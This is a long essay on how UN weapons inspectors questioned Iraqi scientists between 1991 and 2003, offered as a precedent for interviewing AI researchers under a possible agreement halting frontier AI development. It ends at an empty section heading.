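# Inspectors' interviews of weapons scientists in Iraq as a model for questioning AI researchers

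## Why inspectors question people as well as search sites

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors spent more than seven years in Iraq looking for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. They returned for sixteen weeks before the invasion of 2003. They searched buildings, took samples, read documents, and questioned the scientists, engineers and officials who had run the weapons programmes. By the end they had stronger rights to question people than any other inspectorate has had. Some people drafting international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) want inspectors to interview AI researchers. Iraq is an unusually useful precedent because, after the invasion, investigators could compare many of the scientists' answers with what they found.

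### The inspectors and their mandates

The inspections began as a condition of the cease-fire. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons and place its weapons-usable nuclear material under the control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. The embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so the country's economy depended on what the inspectors reported.

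The IAEA took on the nuclear part of the work, and the UN set up a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to do the rest. An exchange of letters with Iraq in May 1991 gave the inspectors the right to arrive without notice, copy records, take samples and conduct interviews, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). The first IAEA team went in that month and the first UNSCOM team in June.

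In a report on its own work, UNSCOM (1999) described the Council's three-step system: Iraq would disclose what it had, the Commission would verify the disclosure, and the weapons would then be destroyed under international supervision. If Iraq had disclosed everything, interviews would have been a minor part of the job, used to have people explain a true declaration. But Iraq's disclosures were incomplete from the start. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, on 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having any biological weapons programme. That same year it secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons on its own, which the resolution did not allow, and hid others. The Commission therefore had to do detective work that nobody had planned for.

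For four years, Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, dates the first admission of an offensive research programme to 1 July 1995. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the director of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then took inspectors to his farm and showed them hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and inspectors learned that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. From then on, they gave more weight to interviews and document searches and developed specific procedures for both.

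Relations between Iraq and the inspectors broke down in 1998, and the inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes. In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone but that important questions remained. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council adopted resolution 1284 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Paragraph 4, as reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, required Iraq to give UNMOVIC access to all officials and "other persons under the authority of the Iraqi Government" whom the commission wished to interview.

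Iraq rejected the resolution. The country went almost four years without inspections, apart from routine IAEA visits to declared nuclear sites. Under threat of invasion, it agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return, and in November the Council passed resolution 1441, which added a right to private interviews and to interviews outside Iraq. Inspections resumed on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of some 12,000 pages, in which it maintained that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, described the document as largely recycled from old declarations. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew on 18 March 2003, a day before the invasion began.

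### What a person can supply that a building cannot

Much of the equipment in a weapons programme also has civilian uses. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, and an inspector who sees it clean and idle cannot tell which it was used for. Inspectors may not be able to tell a weapon's purpose by looking at it either. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* recounts that early inspectors had to ask what the markings on certain bombs meant, and the Iraqis replied that the bombs were for special chemical agents. The inspectors had no grounds to doubt this. In September 1991 they supervised the destruction of many empty bombs at Muthanna, the centre of the chemical programme, and counted them by type without recording the markings. Some turned out to be biological bombs, so the Iraqis' explanation had been false.

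Inspecting a building also reveals little about a programme's past. The standard example is the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) traces how Iraq's account of it changed. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done laboratory research on VX. In 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of much wider activity, Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. Several kinds of evidence, some of it gathered only after that declaration, exposed undeclared VX work. Purchase records showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the precursor chemicals, and former suppliers helped to confirm this. Document searches turned up some records, defectors described how Iraq had put VX into weapons, and laboratories found VX's breakdown products. Interviews with scientists and technicians "helped to identify gaps" in the declarations, according to UNMOVIC. That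 contribution was modest, but sampling depended on this kind of knowledge. Inspectors found the chemical traces on process equipment only in 1997, after they had established that Iraq made VX and worked out which plant it had used.

The hardest questions concerned things that no longer existed. Iraq said it had made 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs and had destroyed more than 1,000 of them itself. UNSCOM could not account for about 500 of these because of the state they were in. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed many of the relevant papers, and it filled parts of its later declarations from memory, best guesses and back-calculation. When records are missing, the people who took part may be the only source left. UNMOVIC gives the example of bulk biological agent that Iraq had destroyed at a site it never declared. Years of site inspections had not revealed this, and Iraqi scientists admitted it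 only in 2004, to the US-led Iraq Survey Group that searched for weapons after the invasion.

People can also name others who worked on a programme. About thirty civilian and military facilities contributed to the biological programme, and an inspector who knew about one did not automatically know about the rest. Trained staff were also scarce, and UNMOVIC counts the supply of qualified scientists and engineers among the factors that limited the chemical programme. When so few people can do the work, a list of them helps inspectors map the programme. Each name also gives inspectors someone else to ask about the same event, which is one of the few ways to test an answer when the physical evidence is gone.

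Even so, UNSCOM ended its work convinced that Iraq still held relevant documents and that these, rather than testimony, were the best hope of filling the gaps in its knowledge. But the inspectors learned that documents are easy to destroy, hide, withhold and forge, and UNMOVIC came to think that documents alone were unlikely to expose a concealed programme. In practice, both commissions relied heavily on what people told them. They questioned people through interpreters who could not be expected to know missile guidance and microbiology equally well, and inspectors who compared notes after an interview sometimes found that they had understood the same answer very differently.

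### Interviews and other kinds of questioning

UNMOVIC treats interviews as a special type of inspection, separate from the conversations that inspectors have with managers and heads of department while touring a site. The inspectors choose the person and the subject, and they sometimes give the state notice so that it can produce the right people. The fourth paragraph of resolution 1284 required Iraq to allow access to its scientists, but it did not require the scientists to say anything. After an interview, the scientist normally goes home to a country whose government he or she may just have contradicted. UNMOVIC describes a "delicate balance" between getting the information and not endangering someone who makes a mistake or lets slip an embarrassing fact.

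A whistleblower is an insider who decides to report a violation. That decision is itself informative, since few people take the risk without good reason. An interviewee has not chosen to come forward, and if he denies that a secret programme exists, the inspector learns little from the denial alone, because an honest scientist and a well-coached one would both give that answer.

Debriefing is the questioning of a defector, someone who has left the country and is, for now, beyond the state's reach. Intelligence services usually do it, although UN inspectors interviewed Hussein Kamel in Jordan. Defectors can speak more freely than a scientist in Baghdad, but they may also want something from their hosts, such as asylum or money, and a dramatic story can help them get it. UNMOVIC names the informant known as Curveball as a source of misleading, wrong or outdated information. When governments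 passed on such material, the inspectors received the report but could not question the person behind it. The offer of interviews abroad in resolution 1441 was in effect an attempt to give interviewees some of a defector's safety while leaving the questioning to the inspectors.

Interrogation is the questioning of a prisoner by whoever holds him. The Iraq Survey Group questioned Iraqi scientists after the regime had fallen, some of them in detention. They no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein, but their freedom could now depend on their questioners. Their admissions are valuable for checking what scientists had told the UN earlier, but they are poor evidence of what an inspector could have learned from the same people in 2002, when they and their families still lived under the regime.

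### Why the question arises for AI

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody was continuing forbidden research under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms (the methods developers use to build and train models). Large data centres are hard to hide, but work on algorithms is much easier to conceal, and an agreement that controlled only chips would let it continue.

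AI research can take little equipment. In an analysis Scher cites, Barnett estimated that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. H100s are Nvidia chips made for data centres, and eight are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. By contrast, more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had a part in Iraq's chemical, biological and missile purchases, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq could not erase the traces these left abroad. A small team working on training methods might leave no such traces.

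Many ideas that work in small experiments, however, fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret project that wanted to push the frontier would therefore eventually need bigger test runs, which Scher expects to be easier to detect. Interviews might therefore help mainly in detecting the earlier stage, when the work consists of a few people, some code and a modest number of chips.

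Those people are at least fairly few. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, depending on where one draws the line. Iraq's nuclear programme alone employed thousands of scientists, according to Squassoni, so inspectors have faced numbers like the lower estimate before. They may have fewer people to question in future, because AI companies are automating their own research. Scher thinks it likely that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force.

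Answers from AI researchers may also be harder to verify. In Iraq, inspectors could compare a scientist's answer with a bomb fragment, a supplier's invoice or a chemical trace. If algorithmic research leaves little evidence, inspectors will have more reason to question the researchers but less to check their answers against. Judging whether interviews would still be worthwhile requires knowing what they yielded in Iraq, where such evidence was available, and which conditions determined the results. These might include what the inspectors already knew, who else was in the room, and what a scientist stood to lose by telling the truth.

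## The interviews of 1991 to 1998 and what made scientists change their accounts

Between 1991 and 1998, Iraqi officials and scientists repeatedly revised their accounts of the banned programmes. The inspectors documented several of these revisions in enough detail to show what the Iraqis first said, what the inspectors then learned elsewhere, and what the Iraqis conceded afterwards. The biggest concessions came after inspectors had obtained evidence from foreign suppliers, or once the leadership had reason to fear that a defector would talk. Questioning contributed less, and was most useful after Iraq had admitted that a programme existed.

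### Four years of denial about biological weapons

In 1991 Iraq admitted to biological warfare research at one site, Salman Pak, and denied having a weapons programme. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned*, Iraq had decided to hide the programme but keep the buildings, equipment and materials. Before inspectors arrived, it removed documents, decontaminated and renovated buildings, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories.

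The most important site was Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq had built in the desert in 1988 to produce biological agents. In May 1991 Iraq declared it as a future producer of vaccines or single-cell protein, which is protein grown from micro-organisms, usually for animal feed. Inspectors first visited in late September. They noticed air-defence units around the perimeter and bunker-like buildings, and the protein business made little economic sense. The Iraqis gave explanations that UNMOVIC concedes were convincing. Twelve samples from the equipment showed no biological agents. The inspectors, who were experts in biological warfare, assumed that nobody would grow pathogens in a plant with so little containment, but Iraq had accepted the risk.

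The team disagreed about what it had seen. Its debriefing report called Al Hakam "highly suspicious", while the executive summary of its inspection report found "absolutely no evidence" that the site had taken part in a weapons programme. UNMOVIC suggests that the summary had more influence on what UNSCOM did next. Inspectors returned in each of the following three years without finding proof. Foreign intelligence did not help much either, since none of the suspect sites governments named had belonged to the programme.

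The breakthrough came from import records. A government told UNSCOM about exports to Iraq of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories and factories culture bacteria, and Iraq could not explain what it had done with the large quantities it had bought. A scientist who says that a factory makes animal feed can describe the work fluently without revealing anything. Once inspectors know how much growth media the country bought, he also has to say where it went, and his answer has to fit the factory's output and what his colleagues say.

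*Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) sent the Security Council an UNSCOM report that describes the next steps. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials to make biological agents, and it gave Iraq the evidence. On 1 July Iraq acknowledged what the imports implied, an offensive programme that included production at Al Hakam. It still denied having put any agent into weapons, which the imports could not show. In August, after Hussein Kamel had fled to Jordan, Iraq admitted that it had filled biological weapons and deployed them for combat use. It also admitted producing agents at two civilian sites, a vaccine plant at Dora and an agricultural research centre at Fudaliyah.

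UNMOVIC lists interviews, Iraq's declarations, documents, site inspections and trade data as the sources that revealed inconsistencies in the cover story. UNMOVIC also mentions attempts to buy fermenters and spray driers, and conferences that people from the programme had attended. All of this evidence was circumstantial, and UNMOVIC doubts that it would have convinced the Security Council without a confession.

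The inspectors may have missed a chance to learn the truth earlier at Dora, a vaccine plant. They visited it repeatedly from September 1991, took no samples before 1995, and judged it legitimate because it still matched its original design. In fact the weapons programme had taken it over in 1990, suspended vaccine production and made botulinum toxin there. Most of the people who made the toxin came from Al Hakam, but UNMOVIC argues that the plant's regular staff must have noticed something, because a different organisation was paying their salaries and new walls had gone up. The inspectors never questioned them. Many would have been too frightened to talk about weapons, but a question about who paid their wages in 1990 would have been harder to prepare for, and a pay slip could have confirmed the answer.

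### Hussein Kamel in Amman

Baghdad changed its position before UN inspectors had heard anything from Kamel. On 21 August 1995 the Middle East Economic Survey (MEES) reported that the government was blaming him for hiding information that it now wished to disclose (*The Political Scene*, 1995). MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reports that the government had also withdrawn a deadline it had set for Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and invited him to Baghdad. By the time Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August, UNSCOM knew of the documents hidden at Kamel's farm and was preparing to study them. The most likely explanation is that the leadership expected Kamel to reveal everything and wanted to disclose the information first, which would mean that the prospect of his interview was more productive than any interview that took place.

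The meeting lasted about three hours. The UNSCOM inspector Nikita Smidovich wrote up his notes as UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, which lists only Ekeus, Smidovich, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court besides Kamel. No Iraqi official was present, and Kamel had brought several relatives out of Iraq with him. He was therefore about as free of Iraqi control as any witness could be, although his Jordanian hosts' interpreter was in the room.

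For much of the evening the inspectors told Kamel what they knew and he agreed. When he said that there had been very few biological missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. Smidovich showed him where the group led by the microbiologist Rihab Taha stood on a chart of the biological programme. Kamel recalled that a university scientist had been her superior but could not remember the name. Smidovich suggested Hindawi, and Kamel agreed. Such answers are weak evidence, because someone who had forgotten or wanted to be agreeable would have given them too. In 1999 UNSCOM still had no conclusive evidence that Iraq had made only 25 biological missile warheads.

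He also volunteered that blueprints survived on microfiche and that employees of the military industries had taken documents home on instruction. He said two Russian missile launchers and computer disks with nuclear information were hidden in one place, and that Saddam Hussein's son Qusay knew where. An army major who had come to Jordan with him joined the meeting and confirmed that missile moulds had been on his own farm until 1992, but knew nothing about the launchers.

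Kamel's most important statement was that Iraq had kept designs and production tools but no weapons: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He gave conflicting dates for the destruction of the biological weapons. He first said it happened after inspections began. When Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces, he said it happened before they came, and then that it happened in the month they arrived.

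Several of his other claims can be compared with what inspectors established from other sources.

| What Kamel said in August 1995 | What inspectors established from other sources |
|---|---|
| Iraq had no long-range missiles left | By November 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles, though it could not verify the fate of seven made in Iraq |
| Special forces were hiding two Russian launchers | In August 1997 UNSCOM identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers; it had supervised the destruction of the only other one, a training launcher, in 1991 |
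| Warheads separated from the missiles fired at Israel | Iraq had not made separation operational before the 1991 war, according to UNMOVIC |
| Missiles carried proximity fuses, which explode above the ground | Deployed missiles had only impact fuses, according to UNMOVIC |
| Iraq had turned VX into a working binary weapon, whose components mix only on firing | UNMOVIC saw signs that research on true binary weapons had not succeeded by the end of 1990 |

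He was nearly right about whether missiles remained, and he was probably wrong about the launchers, unless Iraq destroyed them later and added the wreckage to the older remains. He repeatedly overstated Iraq's technical achievements. He had run the military industries and was proud of them, and his engineers may have told him that things worked when they did not. He was free to speak, but he was not a good witness on subjects he knew only from reports.

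He also had his own interests. He was calling for the overthrow of his father-in-law and denied any responsibility for the concealment. Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, described him as "almost certainly dissembling" when he told *Time* that he had not met CIA officials. But he was seeking foreign help against Saddam Hussein and had little to gain from saying that the weapons were gone, which makes that claim more credible than most of what he said.

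UNSCOM did not treat Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone as conclusive. The August disclosures had shown that the Commission's earlier favourable conclusions rested on declarations it had taken at face value, so it now wanted documents or physical remains. Kamel could supply neither for weapons that no longer existed. Governments used the parts of his evidence that suited them. In October 1995 a British minister, David Davis, told Parliament that UN and IAEA reports had drawn on "useful information" from him (Hansard (1995)). President Bush in October 2002 and Colin Powell in February 2003 cited Kamel in arguing the case against Iraq. Democracy Now! recounts that *Newsweek* then obtained the interview record, which included his statement that the weapons were gone. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles.

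### The hidden centrifuge site

The Amman meeting also provides a nuclear case. Iraq had admitted to the IAEA that it had worked on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and had described the project in detail. But it insisted that the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. The IAEA believed that the real centre was at Rashdiyah, on former Ministry of Agriculture premises. It also knew from a German company, Interatom, about a separate centrifuge factory at Furat.

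Zifferero asked Kamel about the centrifuge project without naming a place. Kamel said it was in a department of the Ministry of Agriculture at Al Salih. Zifferero asked whether he meant Rashdiyah, and Kamel said it was between the two. From then on, Kamel mostly responded to what Zifferero told him. Zifferero described Rashdiyah as the place where Iraq had developed the centrifuges and asked why Iraq had claimed Tuwaitha instead. Kamel replied that nobody from the centrifuge project had been at Tuwaitha, and that Iraqi officials had named it "to divert attention". He first said that Rashdiyah was the only site, not Furat, but when Zifferero mentioned Interatom, he agreed that Furat was for producing large quantities. Because Kamel mentioned the Ministry of Agriculture before Zifferero had suggested any place, that answer was his strongest confirmation of what the IAEA believed.

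This lie would have been hard to expose with technical questions, because the scientists had built centrifuges and could describe them truthfully. Only the location was false. Zifferero could challenge it because he already had another location in mind. He could get an answer because he was talking to someone Baghdad could no longer punish.

Later in the same conversation, Zifferero said that the Iraqi government had told the IAEA about a crash programme, begun after August 1990, to make a bomb from the uranium fuel of its French and Russian reactors. Kamel replied that this was not true, because the centrifuges had not been ready. But UNMOVIC also refers to a crash programme, for which an Iraqi general proposed a nuclear warhead that would fit the Al Hussein missile. Although the government had concealed a great deal, it had given the inspectors a better account of this point than Kamel,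 a defector, did.

### What Iraq conceded about VX, and what it did not

Iraq's account of VX changed in a similar way at first. Iraq initially declared only laboratory research, but in 1996, once UNSCOM had evidence of more, it admitted making 3.9 tonnes. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq also said then that it had made 60 tonnes of key precursor chemicals and acquired some 650 tonnes of others. It acknowledged that it had decided to hide parts of this work, and said that in 1991 it had destroyed the VX, the key precursors, about 150 tonnes of the other chemicals and the relevant records.

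After that, interviewers had little left to check answers against. Iraq supplied documents on its 1988 VX work but nothing verifiable on its 1990 work. It said that an intermediate product made in April 1990, which the Iraqis called "Dibis", had been impure and had spoiled within two days. Dibis could normally keep for months and needed only one more step to become VX, so a usable batch would have mattered a great deal. UNSCOM asked for a technical explanation of the failure and never got one, which exposed a gap in Iraq's account but not the reason for it. Iraq might have been hiding a good batch, or its chemists may not have known why theirs went wrong. UNMOVIC describes a staff that applied laboratory results directly to industrial production and did not understand the problems of working at that scale.

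Iraq also denied ever having put VX into weapons, although Kamel had said in Amman that it had filled bombs with VX in the last days of the war with Iran. In 1998 a laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq disputed the result, and three laboratories then analysed a second set of fragments. All three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX. The Iraqis maintained their denial. They had changed their account of the growth media, where the purchases were beyond dispute and they had no innocent explanation, but they could still dispute the laboratory evidence on VX.

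### How the inspectors questioned people

UNSCOM's inspectors had no common method of interviewing. Their technique depended on their personality and on how well they knew the subject. UNMOVIC found that many asked vague questions in the hope of getting a lead, which rarely worked. It recommends that interviewers know the topic thoroughly and plan who will ask which question and when. It also advises them to test the recording equipment just before they start, because some of the UN's audio recordings were unintelligible and some of its videos were almost useless.

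Questioning several people about the same event could produce useful evidence. In 1995 Iraqi scientists, a veterinary surgeon and workers all described field trials of the R-400 as a biological bomb. They gave the site and said that the trials had used many animals and six bombs, two for each of three fillings. Iraq included the trials in its declaration of June 1996 but later denied that they had taken place. UNSCOM found it very difficult to reconcile the denial with such specific accounts from people in different jobs. Their agreement did not prove that the trials had happened, but it gave the inspectors a reason to doubt the denial.

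The inspectors also compared testimony with documents and samples. Iraq first claimed to have filled 166 R-400 bombs. After producing a diary that recorded the destruction of 157, it reduced the number filled to 157 by lowering the figure for aflatoxin bombs from 16 to seven. Iraq also changed its account of the missile warheads. In September 1995 it said that it had filled 15 with botulinum toxin and ten with anthrax spores. After several changes, it settled on 16 with botulinum toxin, five with anthrax spores and four with aflatoxin. In 1998 UNSCOM found anthrax traces on containers from at least seven warheads. Within months Iraq suggested swapping the figures for anthrax and botulinum.

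A senior Iraqi official, Amer Rashid, explained that the new figures came from mathematical reasoning and the results of the warhead analysis. So Iraq had used UNSCOM's evidence to repair its account, and the inspectors learned almost nothing new. Psychologists have since tested whether interviewers do better by withholding such evidence until the other person has committed to a story.

UNSCOM concluded that the frequent changes "cast doubt on the entire Iraqi declaration on weaponization". That may have been too harsh, because Iraq openly described some of its figures as guesses, and honest people reconstructing the events of 1990 without records would also change a number when someone showed them a diary or a laboratory result. By 2007 UNMOVIC thought much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. It also criticised the inspectors for treating interviews like court testimony and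 dissecting loosely worded remarks, even though two translators often understood the same Iraqi document differently.

### Officials who spoke for the scientists

Iraq could keep inspectors from getting useful answers without anyone telling a direct lie. Sometimes it did not produce the people they had asked for. At other times a senior official took over the interview.

Iraq's changing account of its missile launchers shows how this limited what evidence could achieve. Iraq first claimed to have lost several imported launchers in the war with Iran. In March 1992 it said that it had destroyed them itself in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM established that this was also wrong and presented its finding in July 1997. A month later, Iraq changed the date it gave for destroying five launchers to October 1991. In September, Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, asked why Iraq had kept proscribed missile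 equipment after the cease-fire. In front of him, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts not to discuss it. The inspectors had forced Iraq to correct its account of what happened and when, but only the Iraqis in the room could explain why it had kept the equipment.

Meeting abroad did not solve the problem if the scientists came as a delegation. For two years Iraq had said that it designed certain aircraft tanks to spray anthrax spores. At a technical meeting in Vienna in March 1998, Lieutenant General Amer al-Saadi announced that the agent was botulinum toxin. His experts, who should have known the details, could offer no technical information to support him. On another occasion an Iraqi representative mentioned that cluster bombs had been part of the biological programme. He later formally withdrew the remark, and Iraq denied it from then on.

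Inspectors could still learn from such moments. A retraction showed which subject the authorities wanted to control, and an expert who could not back up his general revealed a weakness in the official version. But inspectors could not tell from either one which version was true.

### What interviews found on their own

Some of UNSCOM's information came almost entirely from interviews. Apart from one letter thanking the staff, everything it knew about a project to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft for spraying biological agents came from people who had worked on it. They were credible on the engineering but contradicted one another about who had managed the project and how Iraq meant to use the aircraft. Interviewees also acknowledged 12 aerosol generators for spraying agents from helicopters, a number Iraq's declaration did not give. They indicated that there was a second spraying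 device, though Iraq officially denied it. UNSCOM also learned from interviews that Iraq had planned to convert 12 aircraft tanks, although it declared only four.

Interviews were also the best source on intentions. Al-Saadi told inspectors in 1998 that Iraq had developed biological weapons as a stopgap until its nuclear programme succeeded. The inspectors could not have learned this from fermenters or invoices, but they also had no way to check it.

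All these statements came after August 1995, from people whose government had already admitted that the biological programme existed. They added detail, only part of which UNSCOM could confirm. In the biological, VX and centrifuge cases, no interview inside Iraq exposed the hidden work by itself. Import records, documents, samples and defectors gave the inspectors something specific to ask about, and interviews then helped them find where the official account failed. Even this use of interviews required caution, because UNMOVIC warns that a deception campaign can influence interviews as well as documents.

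On missiles, UNMOVIC found documents more reliable than interviews, because memory and differing perspectives affected what people said. A document also changed the accounting for chemical weapons. In July 1998 inspectors found a record of how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer aerial bombs than Iraq had declared, a discrepancy that seven years of questioning had not revealed. This invalidated the starting point for UNSCOM's estimate of what remained in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to give it back.

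## The right to interview scientists abroad with their families

Iraq decided which scientists UNSCOM could interview, Iraqi officials sat in the room, and the scientists then went home to a government that could punish them. These were the main obstacles for UNSCOM's interviewers, and better questions could not have removed them. The UN Security Council tried to remove them with *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted on 8 November.

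### What the resolution granted

Paragraph 5 contains most of the interview rights. It first requires Iraq to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access to all officials and other persons" the inspectors wish to interview. Resolution 1284 had already required access to people three years earlier, so the important new word was "private". A week after the vote, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told reporters that most past interviews had gone rather well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated the person being interviewed in quite a number of them. *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, quotes his remarks. "Immediate" mattered too, because any delay gives officials time to agree on a story with the scientist.

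The inspectors could also hold interviews "in the mode or location" of their choice. They could decide whether to meet people singly or in groups, whether anyone could tape the conversation, and whose building to use. But according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*, Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that the people UNMOVIC had asked to interview would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate, the agency that dealt with inspectors, or with an Iraqi official present.

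The phrase was missing from an early American and British draft published by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq. But it closely matches a sentence in a letter that Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the IAEA, sent to Iraq on 8 October. The Council attached the letter to the resolution and made it binding. Under the same letter, the monitoring directorate would still supply escorts to help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview.

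Paragraph 5 also let the inspectors hold interviews "inside or outside of Iraq". A private room in Baghdad was of little use if Iraqi intelligence had bugged it or was watching who went in. The inspectors could "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members", so that the state could not use a scientist's wife and children to keep him silent.

The early draft said that interviews "shall occur" without Iraqi observers, but the final text said that they "may", at the sole discretion of the inspectors. The change allowed inspectors to invite officials to a technical discussion where their presence did no harm. It also allowed a frightened scientist to ask for a witness, and let the inspectors decide whether an interview on those terms was better than none.

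The draft would also have let each permanent member of the Council recommend whom to interview and under what conditions, and receive a report on the results. The final text lets all UN member states make these recommendations and sends the results to the whole Council, which made it a little harder to portray the inspectors as working for Washington. Britain planned to give UNMOVIC a list of the ten people it most wanted interviewed.

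Inspectors can ask to interview only people they know about, so paragraph 7 entitled them to the names of everyone who was working or had worked on the banned programmes. Blix asked for the names on 12 December, and Iraq supplied more than 500, according to the IAEA. About 400 of them concerned chemical, biological and missile work, but UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people in those programmes. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) called the list inadequate because it left out even people whom Iraq had named in its own earlier declaration. The nuclear inspectors did better, receiving an updated list of 430 key technical staff that covered the great majority of the people who mattered, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

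A list of names is easier to check than most testimony, because inspectors who already know some of the names can see at once whether it is incomplete. It can also lead to other evidence. In February 2003 Iraq named many of the people who had taken part in its secret destruction of weapons in 1991. Blix told the Council on 7 March that if Iraq knew in such detail who had done the work, it must surely also have records of what they had destroyed.

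The resolution had gaps that became important later. It required Iraq to provide access but did not require any individual to speak or travel. It forbade Iraq to threaten UN and IAEA personnel, or states upholding the Council's resolutions, but did not mention threats against the people inspectors interviewed. It did not require any country to take in a scientist who could not go home. Enforcement depended on the inspectors reporting Iraqi interference to the Council, which had warned of "serious consequences", so one scientist's refusal to meet an inspector could become part of the case for war.

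### Washington, the inspectors and Baghdad

The Bush administration wanted to use the new right quickly. On Monday 2 December, in the first week of inspections, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, met Blix in New York and pressed him on interviews. A *New York Times* article by Patrick Tyler, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, described the plan under discussion. UN inspectors would identify scientists with crucial knowledge, who would then leave Iraq, perhaps with their families. American officials would debrief them, pass useful information to the UN and help resettle them under a kind of witness protection programme.

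The American plan differed from the resolution, which gave the interviews to the inspectors. Under the plan, the inspectors would choose the scientists and get them out of Iraq, and the US government, which was preparing for war, would question them. Iraq's vice-president was already accusing the inspectors of spying for the CIA and Mossad. The plan would have made that accusation easier to believe, and could have made scientists more reluctant to meet the inspectors even in Baghdad.

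Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who supported the right, said that discoveries in Iraq had come through defectors. Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, called access to scientists and their families the only innovation in the resolution and said the inspectors would fail without it. The record of the 1990s partly supports their case. Hussein Kamel's defection forced major admissions, but import records had exposed the biological programme before he left. Kamel also fled on his own initiative, whereas an inspector using this right would be asking a government to release one of its scientists.

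Some American officials wanted inspectors to demand that scientists leave Iraq, perhaps without the scientists' permission. Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists* that Blix replied at a press conference, "We are not going to abduct anybody." He added that UNMOVIC was not a "defection agency". Most of the UN's leadership and the US State Department agreed with him, according to Tyler's sources. Blix accepted the case for interviews abroad and called defectors a very important source, but in November he had raised doubts about whether inspectors could take anyone out of a country whose government would not allow it.

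ElBaradei had fewer reservations. He said that the IAEA would "not hesitate to use that authority" if it had to, Dawn reported. But he would interview scientists abroad only if he had assurances that they could obtain asylum or return safely, according to the IAEA (2002), whose spokesman added that the scientists and their families would have to consent. Gulf News reported that ElBaradei wanted these assurances from Washington. The United States could promise asylum, but only Baghdad could make it safe for the scientists to return, and neither the UN nor the United States had a way to make Baghdad keep a promise to do so.

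Iraq said its scientists were free to go abroad but did not want to. Dawn reported that General Amer al-Saadi, by then an adviser to the presidency, said the inspectors knew they could not force a citizen to leave his country. In January, General Hossam Mohammed Amin, the head of the monitoring directorate, said that "nobody is ready to go outside for an interview", according to the Mail & Guardian's *US set to win battle over Iraqi scientists* (2003). Dawn also reported that Hamza, a former atomic energy scientist whose house inspectors had searched, said he would never leave Iraq, even if his government told him to.

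Secretary of State Colin Powell had said in December that Iraq was obliged to make such witnesses available, Dawn reported. The resolution partly supported both sides. It required Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they named. But it only allowed inspectors to "facilitate" the travel of someone who wanted to go, and al-Saadi was right that it compelled nobody to leave. His argument left out the reasons a scientist might not want to.

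### The Senate's visa bill

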